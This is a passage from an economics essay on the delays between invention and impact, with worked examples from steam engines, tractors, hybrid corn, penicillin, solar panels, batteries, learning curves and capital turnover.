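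| Year | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower (£) | Steam horsepower in British industry | Steam's contribution to labor productivity growth until the next date (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 33.5 | 5,000 | 0.01 |
| 1800 | 20.4 | 35,000 | 0.02 |
| 1830 | 20.4 | 160,000 | 0.20 |
| 1850 | 13.4 | 490,000 | 0.38 |
| 1870 | 8.0 | 1.7 million | 0.21 |
| 1910 | 4.0 | 9.7 million (1907) | n/a |

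Crafts added the gain from giving each worker more steam power to the gain from producing that power more cheaply. Between 1850 and 1870, the horsepower of stationary engines per worker grew by 5.2% a year, and income from these engines made up about 1.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 percentage points of productivity growth a year. The fall in the cost of power saved 1.2% of GDP over the twenty years, or a further 0.06 points a year. Railways, which Crafts calculated separately, added 0.26 points, more than twice as much as all the stationary engines. Much of steam's effect on productivity therefore came from railways, which Newcomen's engine could not have powered.

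These estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as factories that could grow larger because power had become smoother and cheaper. Crafts thinks such benefits were probably greater after 1850 than before, so including them would make the gains look even later. The figure for 1800 to 1830 is somewhat uncertain, because Crafts assumed that steam technology did not improve on average in those years. But steam was such a small part of the economy then that another plausible assumption would hardly change the figure.

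Crafts attributes the long delay mainly to the time people needed to understand what steam could do. Under the full-knowledge test, most of the wait up to the 1840s therefore seems to have come from missing knowledge, though engine builders with perfect drawings in 1712 would still have had to make the tools to bore accurate cylinders and build strong boilers. After that, physical limits mattered more, because even with full knowledge Britain would still have had to build its railways. The first major British line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the country had invested the equivalent of 30% of a year's GDP in railways.

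### Why farmers kept their horses

American farm tractors cost about as little in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers bought them much faster after 1940. Farmers had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Many economists concluded that farmers had been too slow to adopt tractors. Sally Clarke, for example, estimated that only about half of the Corn Belt farmers who should have owned a tractor in 1929 had one.

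Economists often explain such delays by frictions, which are obstacles that keep people from acting on a profitable opportunity. Farmers may lack credit, for instance, or have a farm too small to make full use of a tractor. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri tried to reproduce the slow spread of tractors with a model that has no frictions. Its farmers know all the prices, can rent any amount of tractor time, and choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and labor every year.

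The choice between tractors and horses depends on what each costs for the same work. With the value that Manuelli and Seshadri estimated, the relationship is

$$\frac{\text{tractor work}}{\text{horse work}} = A\left(\frac{c_h}{c_k}\right)^{5.46}$$

where $c_h$ is the cost of a unit of work done with horses, $c_k$ is the cost of the same work done with a tractor, and $A$ is a constant. Both costs include the driver's wages. If tractor work becomes 10% cheaper relative to horse work, the ratio on the left rises by 78%. The response is large but not all-or-nothing, so farms as a whole shift gradually as costs change.

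Wages matter because horses need more labor than tractors. Suppose plowing a field takes four hours of labor plus \$1.00 in other costs with horses, and one hour plus \$1.75 with a tractor. At 25 cents an hour, either method costs \$2.00. If the wage doubles to 50 cents, the field costs \$3.00 with horses and \$2.25 with a tractor. By the equation, the ratio of tractor work to horse work then rises almost fivefold, though neither the tractor nor its price has changed. Real farm wages stagnated from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half in the early 1930s and doubled between 1940 and 1950.

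Tractors also improved. Manuelli and Seshadri used the prices, sales and features of almost every model sold from 1919 to 1955 to estimate how much buyers valued each feature. Their quality index more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the average price rose only modestly.

Expected improvement can itself be a reason to wait, since next year's better tractor will reduce the resale value of this year's. Ignoring running costs, the yearly cost of owning a new tractor in the model is

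$$p\left[1-\frac{1-\delta}{1+r}\cdot\frac{\gamma_t}{\gamma_{t+1}}\right]$$

where $p$ is its price, $\delta$ is the share of its usefulness lost each year, $r$ is the interest rate and $\gamma$ is the amount of quality that a dollar buys. Take a \$1,000 tractor that loses 10% of its usefulness a year, with interest at 5%. If tractors are not improving, it costs \$143 a year to own. If a dollar will buy 10% more quality next year, it costs \$221. Farmers who expect rapid progress can therefore be right to keep their horses a little longer.

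The model closely matches the spread of tractors from 1910 to 1960. With wages held at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality held at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few in every decade. The price of horses hardly matters, because it was a small part of the cost of using them.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some values to make the model match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, and estimated others from the years between. They also adjusted farm productivity so that the model's output matched actual output. The model's predictions for farm employment and land prices are a better test, and these had correlations of 0.73 and 0.67 with the data. After 1940, however, the model's farmers gave up horses much faster than real farmers did, as one would expect if real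 farmers faced some friction. The results show that the slow spread of tractors can be explained without frictions, but they do not rule frictions out.

Missing knowledge can delay an invention's adoption even when there is no friction. Farmers may have made the best choice among the tractors on sale, but nobody yet knew how to build the tractor of 1955. When Manuelli and Seshadri treated a 1910 tractor as equal to a 1960 one, actual adoption looked slow. This comparison is close to the full-knowledge test. It implies that knowing how to build better tractors earlier would have brought adoption forward, though Manuelli and Seshadri do not report by how many years. Low wages would still have held some farmers back.

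Early tractors were also suited to few jobs. Economist Daniel Gross's *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (2017) distinguishes the number of farmers who use a technology from the range of crops and tasks they can use it for. Until the early 1930s, nearly all tractors had wheels at a fixed distance apart. They could pull a plow across an empty field, but they were poorly suited to weeding between rows of growing corn or cotton. Farmers who still needed horses for weeding had less to gain from a tractor. Engineers had to redesign the tractor before it could do both jobs well.

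### Finding uses for the laser

The tractor had an obvious use because horses were already doing the same work. The laser, which makes excited atoms give off light in a narrow, intense beam, did not replace anything. Einstein had worked out the physics behind it in 1916, and physicists built the first lasers around 1960. Over the next three decades, people used them to measure distances, navigate, cut cloth, print documents, play compact discs and repair detached retinas. Chemists, surgeons and manufacturers each had to discover that a laser could solve a problem in their own field.

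The laser's most important early use was probably in telephone networks. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the laser, recalled that the patent department at Bell Laboratories at first refused to patent it. Light waves had never mattered in communications, so the lawyers saw little connection with the company's telephone business. Rosenberg points out that they would have needed some idea of what optical fiber would become to see the connection. Doctors in the early 1960s already used fiber to look inside the digestive tract, but it was not yet good enough to carry telephone calls.

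The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at a time. The first fiber-optic one, installed in 1988, carried 40,000, and cables of the early 1990s carried nearly 1.5 million. The lawyers' mistake probably caused little delay, since the laser was of no particular use in telephony without better fiber. Missing knowledge seems to explain most of the 28 years between the first lasers and the 1988 cable, because engineers had to develop that fiber. Even with full knowledge in 1960, companies would still have had to build fiber factories and lay cable across the ocean.

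It is harder to know whether anyone could have found the uses sooner. Rosenberg doubts that people will become much better at predicting them. He prefers the word "ignorance" to "uncertainty" because nobody could attach even rough odds to the possible outcomes. His cases are anecdotes about famous successes, chosen partly because the early forecasts now look foolish, but they include mistakes by experts. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged that a gas turbine for aircraft would be impractical because it would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

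A better calculation might have corrected that committee, but people discover some uses only in practice. Companies introduced beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, to treat irregular heartbeat and angina. By the 1990s doctors were using them for more than 20 conditions, largely because of effects they had discovered after the drugs were in use. Knowing those effects at the start would have saved time, but it is unclear how anyone could have learned all of them without treating patients.

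### The two waits for hybrid corn

Hybrid corn had an obvious use from the start, so it shows how long adoption can take even when an invention's use is already known. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) separated the wait for a suitable local variety from the wait for farmers to accept it. He modeled adoption as a logistic curve whose starting date, speed and final level could differ between states and crop districts. Differences in the starting date mostly reflect when suitable seed went on sale, and differences in speed reflect how readily farmers took it up.

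Breeders had a workable method for producing hybrid seed by 1918, but they had to use it again for each region. Evenson and Kislev (2005) quote Griliches calling hybrid breeding the "invention of a method of invention." *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) dates the availability of good seed in an area to the year when hybrids reached 10% of its corn acreage. This date could partly reflect farmers' acceptance of the seed, but it agreed closely with the year when hybrids first clearly outyielded ordinary corn in local trials (a rank correlation of 0.93).

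Parts of Iowa and Illinois reached 10% in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Counting from 1918, the wait for seed was about 18 years in the quickest areas and more than 30 in the slowest. Once seed was available, use took about 4 to 12 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level. Waiting for a suitable variety thus accounted for most of the delay in both the Corn Belt and the Deep South. For much of that time, Southern farmers, who had a reputation for being slow, had no good variety to plant.

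The lack of suitable hybrids was an informational cause of the delay, but how long each region waited depended on profits and politics as well as on the time breeding took. Seed companies went first to areas with a lot of corn, where they could sell the most seed, and to areas similar to those they already served. A hybrid bred for one growing season could often be grown farther east or west, but breeders usually had to develop new ones for areas farther north or south. Public research stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin started early, while most of those in the South produced little of importance until the mid-1940s. The Southeast also put obstacles in the way of private seed companies.

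Even if breeders had known exactly which plants to cross, they would still have needed several seasons to grow enough seed for a whole state, because corn in Iowa gives one harvest a year.

Profit also explains much of the difference in how quickly farmers accepted hybrids. Hybrids yielded roughly 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere. A 20% gain meant 10 extra bushels an acre on land that yielded 50, but only 4 on land that yielded 20, and the farmer still had to pay for the seed. Griliches found that acceptance was fastest where yields were high and farms planted a lot of corn. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, hybrids leveled off at about 30% to 60% of the corn acreage, because much of the land was too poor to repay the cost.

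A larger gain is also easier to see. If yields vary from field to field by about the same number of bushels on good land and poor land, the number of comparisons needed to detect a gain is inversely proportional to the square of the gain. A farmer who gains half as many bushels therefore needs four times as many comparisons to be equally sure. In Iowa, almost no farmers planted hybrids on all of their corn land the first time. Some of the delay in acceptance therefore came from a lack of information, since farmers with full knowledge would not have needed trials.

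Griliches's explanation is limited because farmers on poor corn land also tended to be poor and to have less schooling, so the data cannot fully separate the effect of low profits from that of a lack of money or education. Griliches later named the hybrids' rising relative yields and falling price as major driving forces, so a farmer who waited a few years might have bought a better product for less, as with tractors.

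### How soon inventions came once they were possible

These delays all came after an invention first worked, but people may also have been slow to invent things in the first place. Potter (2026), in *Technology as a Search Problem*, describes invention as a search through an enormous number of possible designs, in which each piece of information rules some out. On this view, the Wright brothers succeeded largely because they were unusually good at gathering information about what would fly.

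Potter had already tried to measure how long such searches take to succeed in *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, published on the website Construction Physics in 2026. Potter had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimate how early people could have built each of 166 inventions. By these estimates, at least half could not straightforwardly have come more than about ten years earlier. A missing technology, such as a component or material, held inventions back far more often than missing science did.

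The missing technology for the airplane was an engine with enough power for its weight. Such engines appeared around 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date for powered flight, about 15 years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) presents the study as reassuring evidence that most useful technologies arrive soon after they become possible. That seems broadly right, though the wait may have been longer than ten years for up to half of the inventions.

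The dates rest on the AI model's judgment, which nobody can check by rerunning history. With hindsight, it is much easier to list an airplane's parts and find when each became available than to tell whether someone in 1888 could have learned to control an airplane in the air. Historians might choose different dates, and the results also depend on which inventions Potter included.

The study also measures only the wait before an invention, so it does not show how long people took to improve the first version or find uses for it. An invention can appear almost as soon as it becomes possible and still take a century to matter. But the study did find that the missing piece was usually technology, which suggests that one delay leads to others. If engineers take twenty years to make a good engine, everyone whose invention needs that engine has to wait too.

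## Learning to make a product reliably and cheaply

An invention may work well and have an obvious use before anyone knows how to make enough of it. Process engineering means working out how to make a known product reliably, cheaply and in quantity. Like redesigning a tractor, it produces knowledge, so the delay comes largely from what people still have to learn.

### Penicillin from a culture dish to a factory

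In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed that a mold on a culture dish had killed the bacteria around it. Fifteen and a half years later, on March 1, 1944, Pfizer opened the first commercial plant for making penicillin in deep tanks. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* gives enough dates to work out what took so long.

Fleming's assistants tried to isolate the active substance, but it was unstable and they obtained only crude solutions. Fleming's 1929 paper mentioned medical treatment only in passing. Mailer and Mason, in *Penicillin*, report that the biochemist Harold Raistrick tried and failed to produce more of the substance from 1929 to 1932, and could not interest other scientists. In 1930 some of the mold reached Charles Thom, a mold specialist at the US Department of Agriculture, who passed samples on. One American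 researcher confirmed and extended Fleming's findings, but the work then stopped. After the first sulfa drugs appeared in 1935, interest in other germ-killers faded.

Serious work on penicillin began in 1939, when Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford turned their laboratory into a small factory. They grew the mold in baths, bedpans and milk churns, producing up to 500 liters of liquid a week. In February 1941 they injected their penicillin into a policeman with a severe infection. He improved greatly within days, but died after the supply ran out.

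Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the mold to the United States that summer. At a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, Andrew Moyer tried growing it in corn steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch. The laboratory wanted to find a use for this liquid and tested it in nearly all its fermentation work. Moyer had raised yields tenfold by November 26, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service.

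The Oxford group had grown the mold on the surface of a liquid, which was inefficient. A deep, stirred tank would let the mold grow throughout the liquid, but Florey's strain made only traces of penicillin when submerged. The Peoria staff screened other strains until they found one that worked, and then began a worldwide search for better ones. The best came in 1943 from a moldy cantaloupe in a Peoria market. That strain made six times as much penicillin as Fleming's, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*. Researchers then used X-rays and ultraviolet light to create mutants that made even more.

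Highly productive strains of penicillin mold were hard to find, though accounts differ on how many strains made any penicillin at all. Of the 1,000 *Penicillium* strains in Thom's collection, only one besides Fleming's made penicillin. *Structural Variation among Wild and Industrial Strains of Penicillium chrysogenum* describes a wartime survey in which nearly all the strains made detectable amounts, but very few came close to the best.

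Better yields also reduced the amount of equipment needed. If the tenfold and sixfold gains multiplied, fourteen tanks could make as much penicillin as 840 tanks with the original strain and medium.

Some of the know-how for deep tanks already existed. Chemical companies grew other molds in large vats, and Pfizer had used a mold to make citric acid since 1919, as *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* describes. Penicillin was more difficult, and John L. Smith of Pfizer complained that its mold was "temperamental." The mold needs air, but bubbling air through corn steep liquor made it foam badly until the drug company Squibb found an additive that prevented this. Engineers also had to design new cooling and stirring equipment. Purification could destroy up to two-thirds of the penicillin, and freeze-drying eventually gave the best results.

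Smith also hesitated to build a plant. According to The Chemical Engineer, he worried that Pfizer might invest millions in deep tanks while somebody else developed a cheaper method. His worry was reasonable, since by 1941 thirty-nine American drug laboratories had begun trying to make penicillin synthetically, and nobody could know that the first success would come only in 1957.

Pfizer bought an old ice factory in Brooklyn in early 1943 and turned it into a penicillin plant in about a year. The plant had fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks, according to the American Chemical Society (2008), and soon made more penicillin in a month than Pfizer had made in all of 1943.

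| Period | Approximate length | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 to 1932 | 3½ years | Failed attempts to purify penicillin |
| 1932 to 1939 | 7 years | Almost no work on it |
| 1939 to early 1943 | 4 years | Purification, first trials, and the search for better media, strains and tank methods |
| Early 1943 to March 1944 | 1 year | Converting the plant, while the technical search continued |

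With full knowledge in 1928, companies would still have needed a year or more to build a plant, and doctors would have needed time for clinical trials. The year Pfizer took to build its plant may have been unusually short, because penicillin producers got top priority for construction materials. Even if these steps had taken three years, missing knowledge would account for about 12 of the 15½ years.

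That figure includes the seven years without serious work, which a faster way of solving technical problems would not necessarily have shortened. Almost nobody was trying to solve the problems of penicillin in 1935, because almost nobody thought it would make a good drug. The missing knowledge came from Florey's mouse experiment in 1940.

American companies' output then rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944. (Mailer and Mason give 231 billion for 1943, but Bonello puts output at 20.5 billion by January 1944, which supports the lower figure.) A serious infection could require two million units, so the 1943 output was enough to treat about 10,000 such patients and the 1944 output about 800,000. The price of 100,000 units fell from \$20 in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949.

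Britain had access to the knowledge, but *Alexander Fleming* reports that shortages of workers and raw materials, as well as air raids, held back its wartime penicillin output. Most British companies adopted deep tanks only after the war. The same article credits a free exchange of technical information for the speed of American production. Mailer and Mason, however, describe drug companies as reluctant to share what they knew, partly because they feared prosecution under the antitrust laws.

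### What made solar panels and batteries cheaper

Penicillin's price history, like most, does not show how much better methods and larger plants each contributed. Engineers have since found a way to estimate such contributions. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, applied it to solar panels, which cost \$29.07 per watt to make in 1980 and \$1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars.

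They began with an equation for what a panel costs. Leaving out constants, it is

$$C \propto \frac{1}{A\,\eta\,y}\left[sA + cA + p_0\left(\frac{K}{K_0}\right)^{-0.27}\right]$$

where $C$ is the cost per watt, $A$ is the area of a silicon wafer, $\eta$ is the share of sunlight the panel turns into electricity, and $y$ is the share of production free of faults. Silicon costs $s$ per unit of area and other materials cost $c$. The last term covers labor, electricity, maintenance and equipment. It equals $p_0$ in a plant of size $K_0$ and falls by about 17% when plant size $K$ doubles.

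Dividing a saving among several causes is awkward, because their effects multiply. Suppose a panel costs \$4 per watt, its efficiency doubles, and the cost of making it halves. Either change alone would save \$2, but together they save only \$3. Kavlak and colleagues handle this with logarithms. For a cost that falls from $C_1$ to $C_2$, the contribution of a change that multiplies cost by $g$ is

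$$\frac{C_2-C_1}{\ln C_2-\ln C_1}\times \ln g$$

In the example, each change halves the cost and accounts for \$1.50 of the saving. In the real data, efficiency rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001. Applying the formula to each part of the cost attributes about \$6 of the \$25 saved in those years to this improvement.

Next they sorted the changes by source. Improvements that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line counted as research and development. Small improvements from repeated, routine manufacturing counted as learning by doing, and savings from bigger plants and bulk purchases counted as economies of scale. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) used the same approach to compare battery cells from the late 1990s with cells from the early 2010s.

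| | Solar panels, 1980 to 2012 | Lithium-ion cells, late 1990s to early 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost | \$29.07 to \$1.08 per watt | About \$810 to \$210 per kilowatt-hour |
| Research and development | 59% | 54% |
| Economies of scale | 22% | 30% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 2% |
| Other causes | 12% | 14% |
| Largest single change | Higher efficiency (23%) | More charge in the same volume (38%) |

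Research in chemistry and materials science accounted for about half of the total fall in battery costs, and for most of the part that came from research. A standard cylindrical cell held 1.7 ampere-hours in the first period and 3.1 in the second, so the cost of the can and of making the cell was spread over nearly twice as much stored charge.

These shares depend on judgment as well as measurement. Kavlak and colleagues credited half of the saving on materials other than silicon to research and half to scale, because they could not separate the two. They counted yield improvements as learning by doing, though research may have contributed. An earlier study by Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the fall in solar costs to plant size, while Kavlak and colleagues attributed only 8% to it over the same period, partly because Nemet treated every cost as dependent on plant size. Ziegler and colleagues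 tried other ways of assigning the uncertain items and found that research nearly always had the largest share. Green (2019) objects in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* that the solar study overlooks the "butterfly effect" of chance meetings between people and events. Cost equations cannot show whether the industry would have grown at all without these meetings.

Research removes one cause of delay, which is missing knowledge. A manufacturer who had known in 1980 how to make a 15% efficient solar panel could have used that knowledge at once. The delay in reaching economies of scale is physical, because they require a large plant and enough customers to keep it busy.

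Because the effects multiply, the percentages can't be used directly for the full-knowledge test, but the cost equation can. Suppose a factory used the panel design and methods of 2012 but was the size of a 1980 factory, making 17,200 panels a year instead of 3.35 million. By the equation, labor, equipment and other costs that depend on plant size would be about four times as high, and the panel would cost about \$2.30 per watt. Suppliers had also grown. If silicon still cost what it did in 1980 and other materials had only half their proportional fall in cost, the panel would cost about \$3.70 per watt.

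The actual cost in 2001 was \$4.08. Full knowledge in 1980 might therefore have brought forward about two decades of savings, but the remaining fall to \$1.08 would still have required large factories and suppliers. This estimate is probably optimistic, because some methods used in 2012 would not have worked well in a small plant.

Increases in plant size accounted for 8% of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2001 and 36% from 2001 to 2012, when a typical plant's annual capacity grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts. Some knowledge also came late because companies had no reason to pay for research until there was a market. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to create demand for solar power contributed about 60% of the fall in cost, by encouraging private research as well as larger plants.

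### Why a learning curve does not prove learning

Forecasters often skip these detailed causes and use the learning curve, a rule that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Cumulative output is the number of units ever made. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses the rule to estimate what future fusion plants might cost. The formula is

$$Y = aX^{b}$$

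where $Y$ is the cost of a unit, $a$ is the cost of the first one, $X$ is cumulative output and $b$ is a negative number. Doubling $X$ multiplies the cost by $2^b$, so the fall per doubling is $1-2^b$. If $b$ is -0.322, then $2^b$ is 0.80 and the fall is 20%.

Suppose the cost of a pump falls by a fifth each time a company doubles the total number it has made. If a pump costs \$100 when the company has made 1,000, it will cost \$80 after 2,000 and \$64 after 4,000. Once the company has made a million, it must make a million more to cut the cost by another fifth.

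Solar panels have followed this rule quite well, with a fall of about 20% per doubling since the 1970s. It is tempting to conclude that making panels taught companies to make them cheaply, but the curve would look the same if they had learned nothing from production. Suppose progress in other industries lowers cost at a rate of 8% a year, while cumulative output happens to grow at 25% a year. Then

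$$Y = Y_0e^{-0.08t}, \qquad X = X_0e^{0.25t}$$

and eliminating time gives $Y$ proportional to $X^{-0.32}$. Output doubles every 2.8 years, cost falls by 20% in the same time, and the data form a perfect learning curve.

Lower costs may also increase output, since a cheaper product attracts more buyers. Statisticians can try to separate the effect of experience from that of general progress by adding a time trend, but this rarely works when output grows at a steady rate, because the logarithm of cumulative output is then almost a straight line in time.

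Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer avoided much of this difficulty in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020) by studying American military production in the Second World War. Most of the demand came from battlefield needs rather than low prices, and output rose and fell sharply. Ford, for example, began making an armored car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut production steeply by the next spring. The labor hours per car kept falling more or less continuously, even when Ford was making fewer cars.

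Their basic equation is

$$\Delta \ln c = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta \ln Z$$

where $\Delta$ means the change from one month to the next, $c$ is the cost of a unit and $Z$ is cumulative output. The coefficient $\beta$ measures the effect of experience, and $\alpha$ is the progress that would have happened anyway. In the data on labor hours, cumulative output grew by 20.1% a month and $\beta$ was -0.217, so experience lowered hours by about 4.4% a month. The time trend lowered them by another 2.2%, a third of the total.

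| Wartime data | Fall in cost per month | Share due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labor hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 33% |
| Costs of more than 500 military products | 0.8% | 60% |
| War Department contract prices | 0.8% | 54% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), likewise concludes that experience and outside progress mattered to a roughly similar degree. So production does seem to lower costs, but a learning curve that ignores outside progress exaggerates its effect. In the labor data, a simple curve implies a fall of 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, compared with 14% after allowing for the trend over time.

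This evidence is strongest for labor hours. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears when the model includes a separate trend for each category of goods, though the data are too imprecise to rule out an effect. Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly figures on research into each product, and they warn that "experience" may include anything that grows with output. More machinery can also look like learning. Lafond and colleagues cite Peter Thompson's finding that shipyards building the wartime Liberty cargo ships needed fewer hours of labor mostly because they had more equipment.

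The wartime result conflicts less than it seems to with the small shares attributed to learning by doing in solar panels and batteries. The solar panel and battery decompositions counted only small improvements from routine production, while the wartime estimate includes research and investment that came with higher output. Neither approach shows how much of what companies learned from production they could have known beforehand.

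### What engineers could have known before installation

Von Hippel and Tyre traced individual failures in two machines that a computer manufacturer had developed for its own factories. One used a laser to inspect tiny dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other used a robot arm to place components on those dots. After installation, users ran into 27 problems serious enough to need fixing, and 22 of them surprised both the users and the engineers who had designed the machines.

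For 15 of the 22 surprises, the information needed to avoid the problem existed while the engineers were designing the machine. In ten of these, the engineers had the information but did not see why it mattered. In the other five, people in the factory had it, but nobody had thought to ask them. The other seven problems arose from changes that users or other engineers made after the machine was in the factory, so nobody could have found this information in advance.

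The placing machine's camera, for example, worked well with the green boards the factory had supplied as samples but failed on light yellow ones. Factory workers knew that board colors varied, but they did not know that the designers would be interested. The designers also knew that the factory used solder paste, but they tested the machine with adhesive tape, which avoided the cost of meeting rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, components slipped sideways off the mounds of paste.

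So about two-thirds of the surprises were avoidable in principle, but the engineers would have had trouble knowing where to look. Color was only one of many properties of a circuit board, and it mattered only once they had chosen a particular camera and lighting. If a machine has 50 features that could matter and a factory has 200, there are 10,000 pairs to consider. Software might check them quickly, but only if someone had recorded that some boards were yellow.

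Running the machine was a quick way to find these conflicts. Von Hippel and Tyre report that most of those already present showed up within a month of installation. A later article, *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (Tyre and von Hippel, 1997), adds that laboratories and factories contain different clues about what is wrong, so engineers may have to work in both. The sample is small and comes from one company. It also leaves out problems that nobody had diagnosed, which may have been harder to foresee.

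### What automated laboratories could speed up

An automated laboratory, where software chooses experiments and robots carry them out, could test many more candidates at once, which would have helped in the search for penicillin strains. Fleming's mold needed one or two weeks in broth to produce a strong effect. If each test takes a week, testing 1,000 strains ten at a time takes almost two years, while testing 500 at a time takes two weeks.

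But some experiments have to be done in sequence. Researchers found the cantaloupe strain, used X-rays to make a better mutant of it, and then exposed that mutant to ultraviolet light. More robots could test more mutants in each round, but the mold would still need the same time to grow.

A candidate that does well in a small test may also be hard to produce in quantity. Florey's strain grew well enough in shallow vessels but made almost no penicillin in submerged culture. Adding corn steep liquor to the medium increased the yield tenfold, but it also caused foaming, which engineers had to control before they could use it in large tanks. An automated laboratory with only small vessels could have found this better medium without encountering the foaming.

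Faster experiments could help more with batteries, because chemistry and materials science contributed about half of their fall in cost. Much of that half could come earlier if experiments found better materials sooner. Manufacturers would still have to learn to make those materials, and cells containing them, in large amounts. Ziegler and colleagues credit most improvements in battery yields to full-scale production, because pilot lines differ considerably from commercial ones.

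## Replacing old equipment and building new capacity

Once a company knows how to make a better machine, someone still has to build the factory for it, and many customers already own older machines that work. Most of the physical delay between invention and impact comes from the time needed to expand production and from capital turnover, the replacement of existing buildings and machines as they wear out or become unprofitable. Better knowledge can shorten both delays, but only up to a point.

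### How fast new equipment takes over

Suppose an industry has a stock of machines of size $K$. It retires a fraction $d$ of them each year, and the total grows at a rate $g$. From a certain date, every machine it buys is of a new type. After $t$ years $Ke^{-dt}$ of the old machines remain, while the total has grown to $Ke^{gt}$. The old machines' share is therefore $e^{-(d+g)t}$, which gives

$$\text{share of new machines} = 1-e^{-(d+g)t}$$

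Retirement raises the share of new machines as quickly as growth at the same rate, because each leads someone to buy a new machine. If owners retire 4% of their machines a year and the total stock does not grow, half of it is new after $\ln 2/0.04$, or 17.3 years. If the stock also grows by 5% a year, half of it is new after $\ln 2/0.09$, or 7.7 years. Growth of this kind explains why so little of American manufacturing capital in 1919 dated from before 1899.

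In practice, some buyers keep choosing the old type, as manufacturers did when they installed new line shafts after 1900. If the new type makes up only a share $s$ of purchases, the formula for its share of equipment in use becomes $s(1-e^{-(d+g)t})$, which never exceeds $s$.

| Retirement at 4% a year | Years until half the stock is new | Years until 90% is new |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 17.3 | 57.6 |
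| 5% growth | 7.7 | 25.6 |
| 5% growth, but only 80% of purchases are of the new type | 10.9 | Never |

The long waits for 90% replacement are partly an artifact of the formula, which gives every machine the same chance of retirement each year, whatever its age, so a few old ones survive for a long time. If every machine lasted exactly 25 years and their ages were evenly spread, owners would still retire 4% of the original stock each year, but half the stock would be new after 12.5 years and all of it after 25.

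### When it pays to scrap a working machine

Owners don't always wait for a machine to wear out. In *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), the Australian economist W. E. G. Salter set out the rule that they should replace a machine when its running cost exceeds the full cost of a new one, including the yearly cost of buying it. The steam mill in the earlier example cost \$90,000 a year to run and the electric mill cost \$100,000 in full, so the owner kept the steam mill. If a better design had cut the full cost of an electric mill to \$85,000, the owner should have scrapped the steam mill at once, even if it could have run for another thirty years.

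Competition tends to push firms to follow the rule. New firms keep entering an industry as long as the price of its product covers the full cost of making it with new equipment, so the price falls toward that cost. An old plant whose running costs are higher than that then loses money on everything it makes.

A better design can therefore make a large part of the stock obsolete. Suppose the running costs of an industry's machines are spread evenly between \$70 and \$95 a day. If the full cost of a new machine is \$100 a day, none of the old ones is worth replacing. At \$90, a fifth of them are worth replacing, and at \$80, three-fifths are.

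Steady progress shortens the life of equipment in the same way. Let the full cost of new machines fall at a rate $m$ a year, and let running costs make up a share $\phi$ of the full cost of a machine when it is new. If its running cost then stays the same, the owner should scrap it at age

$$T=\frac{\ln(1/\phi)}{m}$$

With $\phi$ at 0.75, as for the electric mill, a machine lasts about 29 years if costs fall by 1% a year and 14 years if they fall by 2%. The real difference is probably smaller, for two reasons. An owner who expects a machine to be obsolete in 14 years has to recover its price in half the time, which raises the full cost of buying one. Research can also produce kits that lower an old machine's running cost, which makes it worth keeping longer.

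In the brick kiln example, owners took ten years to replace half their kilns because they ran each one until it wore out. But a kiln that burned half the fuel might have justified scrapping some old ones early, and an even better design would have justified scrapping more. Part of what looks like a physical delay can therefore depend on how good the new design is, which complicates the full-knowledge test.

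### Skill with the old technology

Salter's rule compares machines, but output also depends on what people in a plant have learned about running it. In *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, Atkeson and Kehoe (2007) included this learning in a model of the decades after about 1870, when electricity and other inventions spread through American industry. Their earlier paper, *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, starts from historians' hypothesis that manufacturers were reluctant to give up expertise tied to the design of their existing plants.

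A simplified example shows how this slows the change. Suppose a plant's productivity is the quality of its design multiplied by the skill of its staff. An old plant has a design quality of 1 and a fully skilled staff, also rated 1, so its productivity is 1. A new plant has a design quality of 1.3, but its staff start at 0.6, so its productivity is only 0.78. If the staff close a tenth of the remaining skill gap each year, the new plant needs a little over five years to catch up. If the old plant's technology were also fairly new and its staff had reached only 0.7, its productivity would be 0.7, and the new plant would be ahead from its first day.

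Atkeson and Kehoe estimated the speed of learning from data on how American manufacturing plants grow and close as they age. With these estimates, their model reproduces the slow spread of new technology and the late rise in productivity growth. A working-paper version of *Modeling the transition to a new economy* reports that the model also reproduces continued investment in old technologies. This could help explain why manufacturers were still buying shafts after engineers had argued for motors.

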